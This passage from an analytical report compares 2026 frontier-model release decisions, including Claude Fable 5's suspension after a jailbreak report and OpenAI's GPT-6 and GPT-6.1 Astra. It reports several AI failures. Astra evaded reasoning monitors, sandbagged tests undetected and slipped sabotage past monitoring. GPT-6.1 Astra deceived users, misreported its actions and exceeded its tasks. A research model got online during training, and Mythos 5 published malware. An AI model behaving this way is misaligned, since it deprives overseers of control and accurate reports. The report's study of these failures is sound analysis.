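The first complaint was about Anthropic's covert restrictions on some of Fable 5's capabilities. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it withdrew the covert limits, reports Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Hidden limits raise a question of honesty towards customers. They also make outside testing unreliable, because a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to do a task or its developer has restricted it.

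Three days after the launch, a US government order took the model offline. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the order as an export control that restricted access by foreign nationals. To block only those users, Anthropic would have had to establish its users' nationality. It shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone instead.

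A reported jailbreak prompted the order. According to Anthropic, the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved having the model fix flaws in a particular codebase. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5, could do what the report described, and that defenders used this ability every day. It objected that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

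Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but its argument about severity is persuasive, because recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would leave very few on the market. The comparison with GPT‑5.5 is weaker. It shows that the demonstration was not alarming in itself, but Fable 5 was a stronger model, and officials may have worried about what else the same method could get from it. Outsiders cannot judge whether any such worry was justified, because the evidence is not public.

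Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order, apparently without changing the model. As part of its agreement with the government, it blocked more cybersecurity requests and sent them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* lists further conditions: the government would evaluate Anthropic's models, and the company would share information about its safeguards and promptly report vulnerabilities.

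Steptoe advised its readers not to rely on a single model for anything critical. Such reliance matters to developers too, because withdrawing a model quickly limits the damage from a bad release but also harms customers who have built their work around the model. Developers that count on withdrawal as a safeguard should include that harm in their scenarios.

Anthropic disclosed a more serious problem later that summer, after the models had returned. Mythos 5 had published malicious software during the misconfigured test. The government's order had concerned what a user might persuade the model to do, but no malicious user was involved in this case.

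### GPT‑6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI published much of its reasoning about GPT‑6 Astra while it was still deciding what to do. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It took these steps before confirming that Astra had reached the Critical level, as its safety margin requires.

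Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model develops attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT‑5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In exercises led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

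The new flaws are better evidence than the perfect score, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

By then the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get stricter refusals. Whenever customers' agents use tools, monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

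OpenAI released the model on 3 September after concluding that the safeguards met its framework's standard, a decision that rests with the chief executive. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, and that ChatGPT's paying customers and outside developers would follow within days. The public version would review code for security but not create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, which included the US government, according to the blog post on Astra. It planned to give more defenders access to these functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

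The least reassuring result, reported in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol.

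The two findings are hard to separate, though. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the graders relied on the model's reasoning to find misbehaviour, some of that drop could be because it was harder to see. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on LessWrong, similarly argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. It also says OpenAI is too confident that Astra can't hide messages in its written reasoning.

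OpenAI's system card had already described the simulated supply-chain attacks that the UK AI Security Institute reported later that month, so customers had some warning, although the card gave a lower rate.

### GPT‑6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to put an updated model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deception than in the earlier model, including failures to report its actions accurately. The model also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

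Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. One improvement was that it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. This is plausible, because an agent that keeps trying will meet more obstacles, and have more reason to get around them, than one that gives up easily.

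Three days before the decision, OpenAI had disclosed the incident of 20 September, in which a research model got online during training. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It said that the model involved was not GPT‑6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI may therefore have had reasons for caution besides the test results. But the delay put it at a disadvantage, since Anthropic launched a new model on the day the news came out.

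OpenAI kept the underlying model for more training. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT‑6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company used the time to establish stronger safeguards.

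It is unclear how much of the original problem OpenAI fixed. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model left known obstacles out of its reports more often, which is similar to one of the faults that kept GPT‑6.1 off the market. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Both GPT‑6.2 models were easier to jailbreak at first, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

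All these comparisons are between GPT‑6.2 and GPT‑6 Astra, not with the model that OpenAI shelved, which may have been much worse. To understand why the shelved model failed and GPT‑6.2 passed, outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests and the score at which OpenAI would have blocked a release. Mowshowitz considers even the similar alignment scores a bad sign, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems to get harder as models improve.

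### Comparing the six decisions

We cannot estimate from these six cases how often testing changes a release or how often a release goes wrong. They all come from two companies, and they became well known because something unusual happened. The public rarely hears about a model that a developer quietly fixed or abandoned.

| Model | Main finding before release | What the developer changed before release | What emerged or happened later |
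|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o update | Good scores, but vague doubts among expert testers | Nothing | Sycophancy in ordinary use; OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Claude Opus 4 | Deception in an early version; help with weapons that Anthropic could not rule out | The model and the safeguards | Contractors' conversations bypassed the weapons filters |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A large increase in hacking ability | The audience | Outsiders gained access |
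| Claude Fable 5 | Frequent recognition of tests | Safeguards, including covert limits | A reported jailbreak; a government order led to a suspension and stricter safeguards |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Critical cyber ability; reasoning that was harder to monitor | The safeguards, the audience and the date | A higher rate of simulated attacks than the system card had reported |
| GPT‑6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorised action than in its predecessor | The date: OpenAI cancelled the release | A successor came out seven weeks later with a related fault |

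When the concern was a model's capability, developers mainly changed the safeguards or restricted who could use the model. Hacking skill is valuable to people who defend software, so OpenAI and Anthropic kept it in the model and tried to control who had access. Vetting customers does much less to address deception, because even a trustworthy customer needs to know what an agent has done. The developers went back to training when the problem was propensity, in the early version of Opus 4 and in GPT‑6.1 Astra.

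OpenAI's two decisions about behaviour, 17 months apart, suggest that it had become more willing to stop a launch, but the evidence differed. In 2025 the model's scores were good, and the only evidence against launching was a few testers' impressions. In 2026 the company had found specific faults in testing. The GPT‑6.1 Astra decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to block a model on impressions alone.

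Outsiders influenced some of these decisions, but only the US government could compel a developer to act. Apollo could advise against releasing Opus 4, but Anthropic was free to decide how to respond and whether to work with Apollo again. The government showed Anthropic little of its evidence, so its intervention is one of the hardest cases to evaluate.

More testing of the models would have caught only some of the failures that appeared after release. A test for sycophancy could have caught the problem with GPT‑4o, since OpenAI already knew about the risk. More red-teaming might have found the reported jailbreak in Fable 5. But the unfiltered contractor conversations and the break-in to Mythos Preview were failures in the systems around the models.
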